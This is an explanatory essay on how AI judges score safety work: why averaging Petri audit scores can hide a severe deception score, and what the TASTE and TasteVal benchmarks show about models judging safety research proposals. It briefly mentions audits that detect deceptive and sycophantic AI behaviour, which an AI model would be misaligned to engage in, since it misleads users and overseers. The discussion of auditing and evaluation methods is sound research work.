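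Safety audits produce many scores at once. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, has one model test another in simulated conversations, and a judge then scores the transcripts on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy. Averaging these scores can hide a severe problem on one dimension. Suppose an audit has 36 dimensions, each scored from 1 (no concern) to 10. A transcript with a 10 for deception and a 1 on everything else averages 1.25, so it looks better than a transcript with a 2 on every dimension.

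Using the highest score instead would put the deceptive transcript first, but it would also raise many false alarms. If the judge wrongly gives a high score on each dimension in 2% of harmless transcripts, and these errors are independent, 52% of harmless transcripts will have at least one high score. An overall verdict could help decide which high-scoring transcripts need a person's attention, provided the judge can tell which are serious.

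### Safety research without an agreed standard

AI judges may not be able to tell good work from bad when experts struggle to agree. Some researchers hope to automate AI safety research, which would require models to recognize a good research idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and a model has to predict which one that researcher preferred.

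The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. None of the other 18 models was clearly better than guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure of 77% is less reliable than it looks. It applies to pairs chosen because one researcher had a strong preference, and before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, and four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, the human estimate is about 70% and Fable 5's score is 62%.

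The researchers used a rubric that left a lot to their judgment. They scored the research direction and the approach separately, and also gave an overall score. An overall score of 5 meant an idea at the level of a full-time alignment researcher, and a 1 meant a typical idea from a language model. The overall score was normally the average of the other two, but researchers could give more weight to whichever mattered more in that area.

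Baig and colleagues tested the models with and without this rubric. It raised Fable 5's accuracy from 46% to 60%, but the average across all 19 models rose only from about 47% to 52%, so the rubric made little practical difference for most of them.

The models didn't always follow the rubric either. They were supposed to focus on the idea rather than on how well it answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on how well the proposals answered it. According to Baig and colleagues, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

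In all these results, the AI judges were asked only for overall verdicts, either one probability per pair or one score per proposal. They were never asked for separate scores on direction and approach that a formula could combine. Testing this would be a natural next step, since the dataset includes the researchers' own scores on both.

Separate scores might not help much, though. When Baig and colleagues sorted the researchers' disagreements by cause, 21% came from valuing importance, tractability and novelty differently, or from combining them differently. Agreeing on a formula might settle those, but it wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalize.

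Experiments can sometimes show whether a research idea works. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems with measurable outcomes and had them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, made an estimated 2.3 times as much progress per unit of computing as the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* and *TASTE* used different models and measure different skills, so they don't show exactly why their results differ. But a model in *TasteVal* learns from each result whether its idea worked, while a model in *TASTE* has to judge an untried idea. If a model's overall verdict on such an idea disagreed with its rubric scores, neither would be reliable enough to correct the other.
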